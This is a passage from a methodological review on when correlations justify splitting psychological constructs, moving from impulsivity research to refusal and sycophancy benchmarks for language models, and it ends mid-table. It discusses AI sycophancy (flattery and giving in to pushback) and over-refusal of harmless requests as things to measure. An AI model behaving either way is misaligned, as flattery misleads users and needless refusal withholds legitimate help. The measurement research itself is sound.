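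Showing that each measure adds to a prediction is not enough to justify splitting impulsivity either. Sharma, Markon and Clark found that questionnaires and tasks together predict problems such as gambling, delinquency and substance use better than either does alone. This is useful to clinicians, but two noisy measures of the same construct would also predict better together, because their errors partly cancel out.

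The case for splitting impulsivity is stronger when researchers compare questionnaires with one another. Carver and Johnson, in *Impulsive Reactivity to Emotion and Vulnerability to Psychopathology*, argue for separating impulsive reactions to emotion from other impulsivity. *Neuroanatomical Correlates of Emotion-Related Impulsivity* describes a questionnaire with two scales for reactions to emotion and one for distractibility and lack of perseverance. The two emotional scales consistently relate more strongly to mental health problems than the third does. In *Emotion-related impulsivity across transdiagnostic dimensions of psychopathology*, emotion-related impulsivity correlated highly with a general factor of mental health problems among 658 undergraduates, though a second study of 421 people did not support such a factor. Some of these links may reflect the wording of the questions. A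 person who is often upset has more opportunities to act rashly while upset, so a high score for emotion-related impulsivity may partly measure negative emotion.

Long-term studies of children help show whether impulsivity comes before the problems linked to it. *Impulsivity during adolescent development* (Gebru, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies that used data from a project following 11,878 American children from age 9 or 10. Urgency, sensation seeking and lack of premeditation repeatedly predicted later health risks, but the results varied between studies. Lack of perseverance predicted whether mild depressive symptoms would persist. Two studies linked contact with delinquent friends to poorer impulse control but not to sensation seeking, which suggests that impulse control and sensation seeking have partly different causes. A third study did link such friends to sensation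 seeking, so this distinction needs more evidence. Steeper delay discounting predicted more sleep problems, larger waists and more behavior problems.

### Genetic correlations

A genetic correlation estimates how far the same genetic variants influence two traits. Researchers calculate it from genome-wide association studies, which test variants across the genome for associations with a trait. Random errors in questionnaire scores pull an ordinary correlation toward zero, but they only make the estimate of a genetic correlation less precise.

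*The Latent Genetic Structure of Impulsivity and Its Relation to Internalizing Psychopathology*, by Gustavson and others, applied factor models to genetic data from up to 22,861 people. A model with five factors fit best, and *Shared genetic liability for alcohol consumption, alcohol problems, and suicide attempt* matches these to the five UPPS-P traits. The factors' genetic correlations with internalizing problems, such as depression and anxiety, ranged from -.10 to .55. *CADM2 is implicated in impulsive personality and numerous other traits* reports that all the impulsive personality traits correlated positively with experimenting with drugs. A single construct can't easily explain why traits that all correlate positively with drug use would range from slightly negative to clearly positive in their correlations with internalizing problems.

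Most scales of the UPPS-P and the Barratt questionnaire had high genetic correlations with one another, so the genetic evidence does not support five equally separate traits. Sensation seeking and perseverance were the exceptions, and *Genomic structural equation study reveals links between anorexia nervosa and delay discounting* therefore treats them as separate from a common impulsivity factor. It also keeps delay discounting separate, and finds that anorexia is genetically linked to discounting and lack of perseverance but not to the other facets.

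Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci*, link delay discounting genetically to a range of mental and physical conditions. *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* describes earlier results in which steeper discounting had positive genetic correlations with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), depression and neuroticism. Discounting is therefore related to some of the same traits and conditions as urgency, even though the two measures look very different.

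The variants in the association studies explained only 4.5% of the variance in lack of premeditation and 8.1% in sensation seeking, so the genetic correlations describe a small part of why people differ. *Impulsivity facets and substance use involvement* included only people of European ancestry, because comparable data for other groups do not exist.

### Is there still a general trait?

Huang, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *Impulsivity is a stable, measurable, and predictive psychological trait*, reply to Strickland and Johnson. They gave 1,676 people 10 questionnaires and 10 tasks, then fitted a bifactor model, with a general factor and six specific factors, to the 48 resulting scores. The general factor accounted for 20% of the variance in all the scores. It was stable over three months and predicted seven behaviors, including impulsive buying and social media use, better than existing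 measures did.

But the general factor accounted for little or no variance in the task scores. Questionnaires supplied 28 of the 48 scores, so if the tasks contributed nothing, the factor would account for about 34% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. This is good evidence that people differ consistently in how impulsive they say they are, but not that the same trait affects discounting or stopping. Participants also reported the seven behaviors themselves, so a general habit of describing oneself favorably or unfavorably could explain some of the predictive success.

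The specific factors also show how strongly the choice of measures can shape a model. Three of the six each corresponded to a single task: estimating time, discounting delayed rewards, and gathering information before a decision. The other three came from questionnaires and covered sensation seeking, sensitivity to punishment, and sensitivity to reward. Adding several scores from another task might well have produced another factor. *Indicators of Impulsivity in Routine Clinical Assessment of Adult ADHD* also says that the number of factors depends on the number and types of measures researchers include.

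Others use clinical data to defend a broad impulsivity trait. *Latent traits of impulsivity and compulsivity* (Chamberlain, Stochl and colleagues, 2017) combined symptoms, personality scores and cognitive measures from 576 adults. A model with one impulsivity trait and one correlated compulsivity trait fit better than a model that merged them. This supports separating impulsivity from compulsivity, but it does not directly test whether impulsivity itself should be divided.

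A narrower shared trait may also explain some of what researchers use the broad label to explain. One candidate is disinhibition, a general lack of restraint that is often equated with impulsivity. *The difference between trait disinhibition and impulsivity* compared measures of both in samples of 400 and 308 people. The impulsivity traits were related to both negative emotion and externalizing problems, which include aggression, rule-breaking and substance abuse, whereas disinhibition was related more specifically to externalizing problems. A shared tendency toward externalizing problems could explain why most impulsivity questionnaires predict drug use, but not why some also predict depression.

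A broad impulsivity score can be useful for screening even if it has several causes. Someone trying to identify teenagers at risk of drug use may reasonably add the questionnaire traits together, since each is associated with higher risk. The total is less useful for choosing treatment, because a teenager who uses drugs to cope with distress may need different help from one who uses them for excitement.

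### Which divisions hold up?

The case for a separate name is strongest for sensation seeking. It correlates less with the other traits even when all of them are measured by questionnaire, so a difference in method cannot explain the weaker correlation. It also barely loads on a common personality factor and has a partly separate genetic basis. Its content plausibly differs too, since enjoying excitement is not a failure of self-control.

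It is reasonable to measure urgency separately from lack of premeditation and lack of perseverance, mainly because urgency is more closely related to emotional problems, although its overlap with neuroticism remains a concern. The genetic studies give some support for treating lack of perseverance as a separate trait. Dividing urgency into positive and negative forms is harder to justify. In the study of young adults, the two scales shared so much beyond the general personality factor that the model fit only after the researchers added a separate link between them.

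Delay discounting and response inhibition are probably different, given their near-zero correlation and the neural evidence, but it is unclear what each measures. Finn and co-authors argue that researchers have been too quick to treat discounting as a basic process behind mental disorders, despite serious doubts about the validity of discounting rates. Inhibition measures are even more doubtful, because different inhibition tasks often barely correlate with one another. Scoring adds to the uncertainty. The study of young adults scored the stop-signal task by the percentage of failed stops, which people can keep low by waiting before they respond. Gebru and colleagues found that task results varied across studies, and they call for standardized scoring.

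Of the proposed divisions, the one between "trait" and "behavioral" impulsivity has the least support as a division by content. A correlation of .10 between a questionnaire and a task is a good reason not to substitute one for the other, but it is not enough to justify naming two kinds of impulsivity.

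## How weak must a correlation be, and how many cases does it take to know?

Researchers often justify splitting a construct with one of two significance test results, neither of which is good evidence for a split. Some report that the correlation between two measures is not significantly different from zero, and others that it is significantly below one.

A correlation is significantly different from zero if a correlation at least that strong would appear in fewer than 5% of samples when the true correlation is zero. Small samples often miss real correlations. Goertzen and Cribbie (2010), in *Detecting a lack of association*, simulated samples from a population in which the true correlation was .20. The correlation was not significant in 71% of samples of 50 people and in about half of samples of 100. Treating such results as evidence that two measures are separate gives researchers a reason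 to test fewer people, since almost any two measures would count as separate in a sample of three.

The test of whether a correlation is below one is also too easy to pass. In simulations from *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales* (Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters, 2025), two measures typically passed if their corrected correlation was below about .92 with 100 people, .96 with 500 or .98 with 1,000. With 1,000 people, two measures that correlate at .97 would therefore typically pass, even though they put people in nearly the same order.

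A better approach is to decide, before seeing the data, the highest correlation that would still support a split, and then check whether the whole 95% confidence interval for the corrected correlation lies below that bound. (If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true correlation.) With a bound of .80, an interval from .10 to .60 supports a split, while an interval from .10 to .95 is inconclusive.

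### Tests of discriminant validity

*An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) compares the many tests researchers use to tell constructs apart. Rönkkö and Cho define two measures as having discriminant validity if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs. They recommend fitting a model with one latent factor per construct and classifying each pair of factors by the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for their correlation.

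| Upper limit | Classification |
|---|---|
| Below .80 | No evidence of a problem |
| .80 to .90 | Marginal problem |
| .90 to 1 | Moderate problem |
| 1 or higher | Severe problem |

In the student data of Miyake and colleagues, updating and inhibition correlated at .63, but the interval reached .96, well above .80, so the pair has a moderate problem. The later reanalysis of attention control by Rey-Mermet and colleagues gives stronger evidence for separate abilities, because nearly all the intervals ended below .50.

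The factor model has to specify correctly which factors each indicator reflects, because ignoring an indicator's link to a second factor makes distinct constructs look alike. Rönkkö and Cho simulated two factors with a true correlation of .70, where two-thirds of one factor's indicators also reflected the other factor. A model that ignored this overlap estimated the correlation at .89 on average, and a model that included it gave .69.

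Researchers can also fit the model twice, once with the correlation free to vary and once with it fixed at the bound. If the free estimate is below .90 and fixing it at .90 raises chi-square by more than 3.84, they can reject a correlation of .90 or higher. This test has the same assumptions as the interval and usually gives the same result. Most researchers instead merge the two factors, as Miyake and colleagues did, but this only tests whether the factors correlate perfectly. Rönkkö and Cho found merging in 43 of 73 articles that assessed discriminant validity in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* from 2013 to 2016.

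Marketing researchers introduced a third test, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), in 2015:

HTMT = average correlation between items from different scales / √(average correlation within scale 1 × average correlation within scale 2)

The estimate of .64 for updating and inhibition, calculated earlier from average correlations, is an example of this ratio. It can be calculated with only one method of measurement, although its name suggests Campbell and Fiske's matrix. Rönkkö and Cho proved that it is Spearman's correction with a reliability estimate that assumes every item in a scale measures the construct equally well. When they simulated scales with loadings of .9, .6 and .3, the ratio averaged .77 for a true correlation of .70 and .99 for a true correlation of .90. Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021), in *HTMT2*, proposed a version that relaxes this assumption. Pieters and colleagues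 object that even the new version can't reveal when systematic errors distort the correlation, whereas poor fit in a factor model can.

All three tests can make a difference in method look like a difference between constructs. With a bound of .80, for example, self-control questionnaires and tasks would easily pass as measures of different constructs, even after correction for noise.

### Why .80 or .90?

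The cutoffs are conventions. In the studies that Rönkkö and Cho reviewed, researchers almost always saw a correlation above .90 as a problem and seldom worried about one below .80. They disagreed about values in between. One team accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at .83, while another criticized grit and conscientiousness as redundant at .84.

Other researchers have proposed cutoffs from .70 to .95. Simulations cannot settle which is right, because the cutoff they produce depends on which true correlations are assumed to be acceptable. Pieters and colleagues describe a simulation study whose recommended cutoff of .85 rested on the assumption that a true correlation of .75 was acceptable and one of .90 was not.

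Pieters and colleagues prefer a bound based on the reliability of the scales. They argue that a construct should be more closely related to its own scale than to another construct. The correlation between a scale's scores and the true scores is the square root of its reliability, so the corrected correlation should be below that square root for both scales. If the reliabilities are .80 and .74, the bound is .86. This rule depends less on custom, but it makes a claim about constructs depend on the quality of particular scales. The bound would be .97 for two scales with a reliability of .95, and .71 for two with a reliability of .50.

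How weak the correlation must be depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A corrected correlation clearly below .80 is enough to show that two measures are not interchangeable, but it doesn't by itself justify abandoning a combined score, because two constructs that correlate at .70 still share about half their variance and may well have a common factor. A high correlation doesn't always rule out a distinction. Rönkkö and Cho point out that biological sex and gender identity can correlate above .99 in a population, although they are different attributes with different causes and consequences.

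### How many cases does it take?

The width of a confidence interval depends mainly on the number of cases, whether these are people or language models. To calculate it, researchers first convert the correlation to Fisher's z:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of cases. The ends of the 95% confidence interval are z plus and minus 1.96 standard errors, converted back to correlations. The table shows this interval for an observed correlation of .20, before and after correcting for noise in two measures that each have a reliability of .50.

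| Cases | 95% interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | -.27 to .59 | -.53 to 1.18 |
| 50 | -.08 to .45 | -.17 to .91 |
| 100 | .00 to .38 | .01 to .76 |
| 250 | .08 to .32 | .16 to .63 |
| 1,000 | .14 to .26 | .28 to .52 |

With 20 cases, the two measures could reflect exactly the same attribute or be negatively related. It takes about 80 cases to bring the confidence interval's upper limit below .80. The corrected intervals are too narrow, because the correction assumes the reliabilities are known exactly.

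More reliable measures reduce the number of cases needed. Suppose the true correlation is .60, the bound is .80, and measurement error lowers the observed correlation by exactly the expected amount. The upper limit then falls below the bound with about 300 cases if both reliabilities are .50, but with about 75 if they are .80. Chance would make the observed correlation higher than this in about half of studies, so researchers need roughly twice as many cases for an 80% chance of getting the upper limit below the bound.

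Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, tracked how correlations change as people are added to a sample. In one example, the correlation between two questionnaire scales was .69 after 20 people and .26 after 274. They then simulated 100,000 such sequences for each of several true correlations and recorded the sample size from which each sequence stayed within .10 of the true value. For a true correlation of .20, 80% of the sequences had stabilized in this sense by 238 people and 95% by 446. For a true correlation of .70, 80% had stabilized by 65 people. They recommend samples approaching 250 for typical research.

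Dean Eckles and André Kretzschmar later reported a misplaced parenthesis in the code, so the margin of .10 was in units of r instead of the intended Fisher's z. In the corrected results in nicebread's *corEvol*, the required sample is about 260 whatever the true correlation, so the general advice hardly changes.

Corrected correlations need larger samples to stabilize. In *At what sample size do latent variable correlations stabilize?*, Kretzschmar and Gignac (2019) ran similar simulations with latent factors and found that typical studies need close to 490 people.

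### Showing that a correlation is close to zero

Two constructs can be distinct and still correlate, so researchers don't have to show a correlation of zero to justify splitting a construct. Some make the stronger claim anyway. Strickland and Johnson, for example, describe response inhibition and delay discounting as largely uncorrelated. Researchers can't show from a sample that a correlation is exactly zero, but they can use an equivalence test to show that it is too small to matter.

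Lakens (2017) describes the usual procedure in *Equivalence Tests*. The researcher chooses bounds, such as -.10 and .10, then runs one test of whether the correlation is above the lower bound and another of whether it is below the upper bound. If both one-sided tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher concludes that the true correlation lies between the bounds. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between them.

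The weak correlation between reported self-control and slowing on conflict tasks would pass such a test. If the 2,641 people studied by Saunders and colleagues are treated as one sample, the 90% interval around the correlation of -.03 runs from about -.06 to .00. Correcting for unreliability with the Stroop study's figures widens the interval to about -.10 to .00, which is just inside bounds of -.10 and .10. This is much better evidence of a near-zero relation than a nonsignificant result would be, although the bounds are only an illustration and the researchers did not set them in advance.

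Few studies are large enough to show that a correlation is negligible. The table, based on simulations by Goertzen and Cribbie, gives the chance of passing an equivalence test based on Fisher's z when the true correlation is exactly zero.

| Cases | Bounds of ±.10 | Bounds of ±.20 | Bounds of ±.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| 100 | 0% | 26% | 85% |
| 500 | 43% | over 99% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 100% | 100% |

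Goertzen and Cribbie warn that bounds of ±.20 or narrower may require 500 people or more, but they did not simulate any sample sizes between 100 and 500. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of passing the test takes about 210 cases with bounds of ±.20 and 850 with bounds of ±.10. Measurement error raises these numbers. If both measures have a reliability of .50, a corrected correlation of .20 corresponds to an observed correlation of .10, so showing that the corrected correlation is within ±.20 takes about 850 cases.

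When neither theory nor practical needs suggest a bound, Lakens proposes using the smallest correlation the study has a good chance of detecting. This is a poor rule for splitting constructs, because smaller studies get looser bounds. A study of 50 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .39, so under this rule a true correlation of .35 would count as negligible.

### Restricted ranges, ceilings and curves

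More cases make a correlation more precise, but it can still be misleadingly low if the cases are too similar. Suppose that researchers select people by their scores on measure X, so that the standard deviation of X in the sample is u times its value in the population. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, selection changes neither the slope nor the scatter around the line. The correlation in the sample is then

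restricted r = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If the population correlation is .60 and the sample has half the usual standard deviation, the correlation falls to .35. If researchers test only the top half of a bell curve, the standard deviation is about .60 of its usual size and the correlation is .41. Correcting for reliability does not solve this problem, because even error-free scores would correlate less in such a sample. Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the population correlation if they know how much X varies in the population. A sample that is too varied raises the correlation instead. For example, shoe size and vocabulary appear closely related in a sample of children of very different ages.

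Tests that are too easy or too hard also restrict the range of scores, because many people get the highest possible score (a ceiling effect) or the lowest (a floor effect). Rönkkö and Cho imagine two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below. Each shows zero when the temperature is outside its range. Both measure temperature without random error, but their readings correlate at only about .45. Correcting for unreliability would not change this correlation, and with a bound of .80, a large sample would wrongly suggest two constructs.

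The effect can be even stronger when each test has only two outcomes. Suppose that 90% of people pass an easy test and 10% pass a hard one, and that a single ability determines both results perfectly. Everyone who passes the hard test also passes the easy one, but the correlation between the results is only .11. Researchers should therefore look at the distribution of scores before interpreting a low correlation, and compare tests of similar difficulty where possible.

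A correlation also understates any relation that does not follow a straight line. For example, a few people have delay discounting rates (k) far above the rest. If the logarithm of k follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, k correlates with its own logarithm at only .27, even though both put people in the same order. A rank correlation, which uses only people's positions in the order, would be 1.

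Rank correlations do not help when the relation changes direction. If very cautious and very hasty children both do badly on a timed test, while those in between do well, caution and test scores could have a correlation of zero despite being closely related. A scatter plot would show the curve.

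## When do correlations between individuals answer the wrong question?

Even a precise correlation from a large and varied sample only describes how individuals differ from one another. Some constructs don't require their parts to correlate, and a claim about mechanisms is usually about what happens inside one individual.

### Constructs that consist of their parts

The Apgar score summarizes a newborn's condition minutes after birth. A doctor or nurse gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin color) and adds them up. The signs often go together, because a lack of oxygen can affect all five. But if skin color and reflexes were uncorrelated, nobody would need to split the score, since its purpose is to count signs of trouble whether or not they occur together.

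Psychologists call this formative measurement, because the indicators form the construct. In reflective measurement, which the earlier factor models all assume, the construct causes the indicators. For example, *melancholia* would cause low mood, tiredness and poor sleep.

reflective: indicator = loading × construct + error

formative: construct = weight 1 × indicator 1 + weight 2 × indicator 2 + ...

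In a reflective model with one factor, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings, so a correlation near zero between reliable indicators is a problem for the model. A formative model allows any correlation between its indicators. Dropping one of ten items from a reflective questionnaire makes it only a little less precise, but dropping heart rate from the Apgar score, which is formative, changes what the score measures.

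*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) gives socioeconomic status as an example of a formative construct. A pay rise increases a person's status without increasing their education. Researchers can test whether status works as a single variable in predicting health, but a good prediction would not show that status exists apart from income, education and the other indicators.

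Critics of formative measurement object that a total can hide important differences. On the Apgar score, a newborn loses one point for bluish hands and feet, which are common and usually harmless, and also one point for a dangerously slow heartbeat. Researchers can choose better weights by testing which ones best predict an outcome, but the weights that best predict health may differ from those that best predict voting, in which case one name would refer to two constructs. Many formative models also assume that the indicators are measured without error.

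The most serious objection, which Borsboom and colleagues raise, is that a researcher can't say both that A causes B and that A is constructed out of B. A developer could define sycophancy as the total unwarranted agreement and flattery that users receive, and weak correlations between the parts would then be no reason to drop the total. But the developer could not then say that a model gives in to pushback because it is sycophantic. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* notes that intelligence researchers have rarely adopted formative models, and argues that they should test the reflective interpretation instead of assuming it.

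### Differences between people and changes within one

Faster typists tend to make fewer errors. In an online study of 168,960 volunteers, typing speed correlated at -.21 with the errors people left in the text and at -.36 with the share of keypresses they used for corrections. These correlations are negative because people differ in skill, and more skilled typists are both faster and more accurate. But any one typist makes more errors when hurrying, so speed and errors correlate positively across the occasions on which that person types.

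A study that tests each person once mixes the two. If a share b of the variance in both measures lies between people's long-run averages, then

r from one test each = b × (r between people) + (1 − b) × (r within a person)

Suppose that b, the share of each measure's variance that lies between people, is .50. Suppose also that people's average speed and average errors correlate at -.40, while speed and errors correlate at .50 within a person. The study would find a correlation of .05, and a researcher might conclude that speed and errors are unrelated. Spearman's correction would not help, because haste affects both measures and so makes their measurement errors correlate. Both measures have a retest reliability of .50, so the corrected correlation is .10, whereas the true correlation between people's averages is -.40.

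Borsboom and colleagues argue that a factor model fitted to differences between people does not describe how any one person produces an answer. They imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence is not one of these steps, though it may explain why Einstein scores higher than someone else. But two equally intelligent people may fail the same item for different reasons, one because he forgets the pattern and the other because he cannot rotate it in his mind.

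The fact that a model fits the differences between people well doesn't make it likely that the model holds within most of them. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations by Peter Molenaar and others in which some people followed a one-factor model, others a two-factor model, and so on. A model with one or two factors fitted the differences between people very well, even when most of them had a different structure.

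In 2004, Molenaar stated the problem using the mathematical concept of ergodicity. Roughly, results about a population apply to its individual members only if everyone follows the same model and that model does not change over time. According to MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*, he thought psychological processes were extremely unlikely to meet these conditions. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell also expect population results to apply to individuals only rarely.

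The philosophical part of the argument is more open to dispute. Weinberger replied in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within individuals. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with showing how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. Whoever is right, researchers who want to know how something works within a person still need data on changes within that person.

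### Three correlations for language models

Researchers can correlate two behaviors of language models in at least three ways, depending on what they count as a case.

| Correlation over | One case | What a positive correlation means |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One model's average score on each behavior | Models that show more of one behavior show more of the other |
| Prompts | One prompt, given to a single model | The same prompts bring out both behaviors |
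| Checkpoints | One saved copy of a model from some stage of its training | The behaviors rise and fall together during training |

Correlations across models, prompts, and checkpoints can differ in sign. Suppose that some developers reward their models for pleasing users more than others do. Models that flatter more would also give in more, so the correlation across models would be positive. Within one model, personal essays might bring out flattery while factual disputes lead the model to give in, so the correlation across prompts would be negative. Across checkpoints, both behaviors might increase simply because the model is learning to hold a conversation. Neighboring checkpoints are also nearly the same model, so fifty of them give much less information than fifty separate models.

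To learn how likely a person is to give each answer, a researcher would have to repeat the question many times and, as Borsboom and colleagues note, brainwash the person in between. With a language model, the researcher only has to start a new conversation, so it is practical to check whether two behaviors have the same structure within each model as across models.

### A general factor without a general cause

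Spearman, who devised the correction for noise, also believed that a single general ability contributes to performance on all mental tests. His evidence was a regularity in tables of correlations. If one factor explains every correlation, the ratio of test A's correlation with a third test to test B's correlation with it is the same whichever third test is used.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced nearly the same regularity with dice. He and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys taking ten tests. A boy's score on a test was the total of a particular set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted toward one test each, and the other 36 toward between two and five, so no die counted toward more than half the tests. The expected correlation between two tests depends on how many dice they share:

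r = shared dice / √(dice in test 1 × dice in test 2)

If two tests use 20 and 21 dice and share 5 of them, their scores should correlate at .24. Spearman's criterion should equal about 1 if there is a general factor, but Thomson's dice scores, which had no general factor, gave an average of 1.04. He calculated that it would take more than 1,000 people to distinguish his table of correlations from one with a real general factor. He concluded only that Spearman's calculations could not settle whether general ability exists.

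Thomson had arranged the overlaps carefully, but in later work he let chance produce them. He supposed that the mind contains a great many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a random selection of them. If one test uses a share p of the bonds and another uses a share q, their expected correlation is √(p × q). A one-factor model with loadings of √p and √q gives the same value. *Measuring mental capacity* confirms that a modern version of the bonds model is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two models imply very different accounts of the brain.

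Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson only cut general ability into pieces, since every bond can contribute to any test. This is fair of the later model, but not of the dice, none of which counted toward more than five tests. Others point out that some very narrow tests are closely related to the general factor, although they should draw on few bonds, and that brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability when the theory predicts a general decline.

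Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, report these objections and propose another explanation, called mutualism. Abilities may help one another to develop, as when a better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. In their model, each ability grows until it reaches a level set by its own resources and by the other abilities:

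final level = own resources + M × (sum of the other abilities' final levels)

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities whose resources were uncorrelated. When M, the strength with which abilities helped each other, was 0, the abilities were uncorrelated too. When M was .05, they correlated at about .5, and a single-factor model fitted well. The result held when the researchers let M vary and made some of the influences harmful. When abilities helped others in their own group more than those outside it, a hierarchical model with four group factors and a general factor fitted the data.

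In this simulation, two people can have the same high average for different reasons, one with exceptional resources for memory and the other with exceptional resources for language. The simulation shows that mutual help is enough to produce a general factor, but not that it explains human intelligence. It does account for the otherwise puzzling finding that test performance in the first three years of life hardly predicts performance at 18, because early differences in the model also poorly predict where a person will end up.

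These explanations make different predictions about interventions. In a one-factor model, improving whatever is specific to one ability leaves the others unchanged. In the mutualism simulation, giving a person more resources for one ability also raises each of the other 15 by about a sixth as much. A researcher who finds a general factor for sycophancy therefore still has to determine whether one tendency produces all the behaviors, several overlapping tendencies do, or learning one behavior during training encourages the others.

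### A common cause without a correlation

If a mechanism M affects two scores with strengths a and b, and nothing else connects them, their covariance is

covariance = a × b × variance of M

When M is the same in everyone, its variance is zero, so the covariance is also zero, however large a and b are. This is why the brightness of two lamps on the same switch can be unrelated across houses. A lack of variation between people also helps explain the reliability paradox.

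Two benchmarks of sycophancy could likewise be uncorrelated across models even if one mechanism produced the behaviors they measure in every model. This is especially plausible if developers train their models in similar ways, because the mechanism might then vary little between models. To detect a shared mechanism, researchers have to change it and see whether both behaviors change.

### What interventions can show

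Neuropsychologists speak of a single dissociation when brain damage or an experiment impairs one ability but leaves another intact. Cronbach and Meehl's patients, who did worse on a maze test after surgery but not on conventional verbal tests, are an example. In a double dissociation, something else impairs the second ability but not the first. For example, the patient H.M. could repeat a short list of digits after brain surgery but could not form lasting memories of new events, whereas another patient, K.F., could repeat only a digit or two but had normal long-term learning.

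A single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder or more sensitive than the other. Suppose that a single tendency to please users produces both flattery and giving in to pushback, each with its own threshold:

probability of the behavior = 1 / (1 + e^(threshold − tendency))

Suppose the threshold is -2 for flattery and 3 for giving in. If further training lowers the tendency from 3 to 2, the model gives in 27% of the time instead of 50%, but still flatters 98% of the time, down from 99%. The training appears to affect only giving in, although it lowered the single tendency behind both behaviors.

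A double dissociation, in which one intervention reduces only the first behavior and another reduces only the second, is better evidence because a difference in difficulty can't explain it. If both behaviors increase with a single tendency, interventions that act only through that tendency can't produce both results unless scores have reached a floor or ceiling. Researchers can extend this test by applying each intervention at several strengths and plotting one behavior against the other. With a single tendency, the points should fall on one rising curve, apart from noise, whatever each behavior's threshold. If the points clearly form two curves, at least two influences must be involved.

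The second influence may still be trivial. A plaster cast on the hand stops a person from writing but not from talking, and a sore throat can do the opposite, yet both activities depend on the same knowledge of language. A double dissociation shows that two behaviors differ in at least one influence, but they may still share others. It doesn't show that each behavior has its own module, since damaging different parts of a simulated network without separate modules can also produce a double dissociation. Patient studies carry a further risk of selection bias, because researchers look for striking cases and are more likely to publish them.

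Noise can create a false dissociation too. Suppose an intervention reduces one behavior by 10 percentage points and another by 6, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first reduction is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, which is not good evidence that the effects differ. Researchers should test that difference directly, and use an equivalence test if they want to claim that the second behavior did not change.

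Such experiments are easier to run on language models than on people. Researchers can train copies of one model in different ways, or change its internal activations (steering), and then measure both behaviors on the same prompts. But a dissociation found in one model may not hold in others, because they may produce the same two behaviors differently. A general claim about language models therefore requires repeating the experiment in several independently trained models.

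## Do measures of refusal and sycophancy correlate across language models?

Some measures of refusal correlate strongly across language models, and others only weakly. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Researchers know much less about sycophancy, because hardly anyone has measured several forms of it in the same large set of models. These studies treat each model as one individual, so noise, method and sample size matter as much as they do in studies of people.

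### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave up to 192 models about 5,000 prompts from eight safety benchmarks. They reduced each benchmark to one score per model using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The probability that a model gives the safe response depends on its score θ and on two properties of the prompt:

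probability of the safe response = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the score at which a model gives the safe response half the time, and a measures how sharply the prompt separates models above that score from models below it.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some of their statistical criteria favored two factors, so they treat only the finding that there are at least two as firm.

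HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, correlated at .89 across 134 models (95% interval about .85 to .92). A correlation this high would be hard to reconcile with treating them as measures of different constructs. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which gives credit for answering harmless requests that look dangerous, were between -.67 and -.77.

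### One dimension with its sign reversed

The sign of the -.7 correlation depends only on which response earns credit. If OR-Bench-Hard gave credit for refusing, the same data would yield a correlation of about +.7. Models that refuse readily would score high on all three benchmarks, and a single dimension could explain most of the pattern. The negative sign alone is therefore not evidence of two constructs, though a researcher who expects all safety benchmarks to correlate positively might read it that way. This is why Rönkkö and Cho judge discriminant validity by the size of a correlation and ignore its sign.

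The sign does matter for averages. With the original scoring, the average correlation among the three benchmarks is -.18, so much of what they share cancels out in a combined score. It rose to .78 after Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard.

A correlation of -.7 leaves room for another attribute, because models may also differ in discernment, or how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose that discernment and strictness are unrelated and affect both scores equally strongly:

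score on harmful requests = discernment + strictness

score on harmless requests = discernment − strictness

If D is the variance of discernment across models and S is the variance of strictness, the two scores correlate at

r = (D − S) / (D + S)

Making a model less strict raises one score and lowers the other, while better discernment raises both. A correlation of -.70 then means that strictness accounts for 85% of the variance in each score and discernment for 15%. If models varied as much in discernment as in strictness, the correlation would be zero, even though the same two attributes produced both scores.

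### Do the factors reflect the scoring methods?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored each benchmark with the tool its creators prescribed. The table sets those tools beside the three factors.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring tool | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
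| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |
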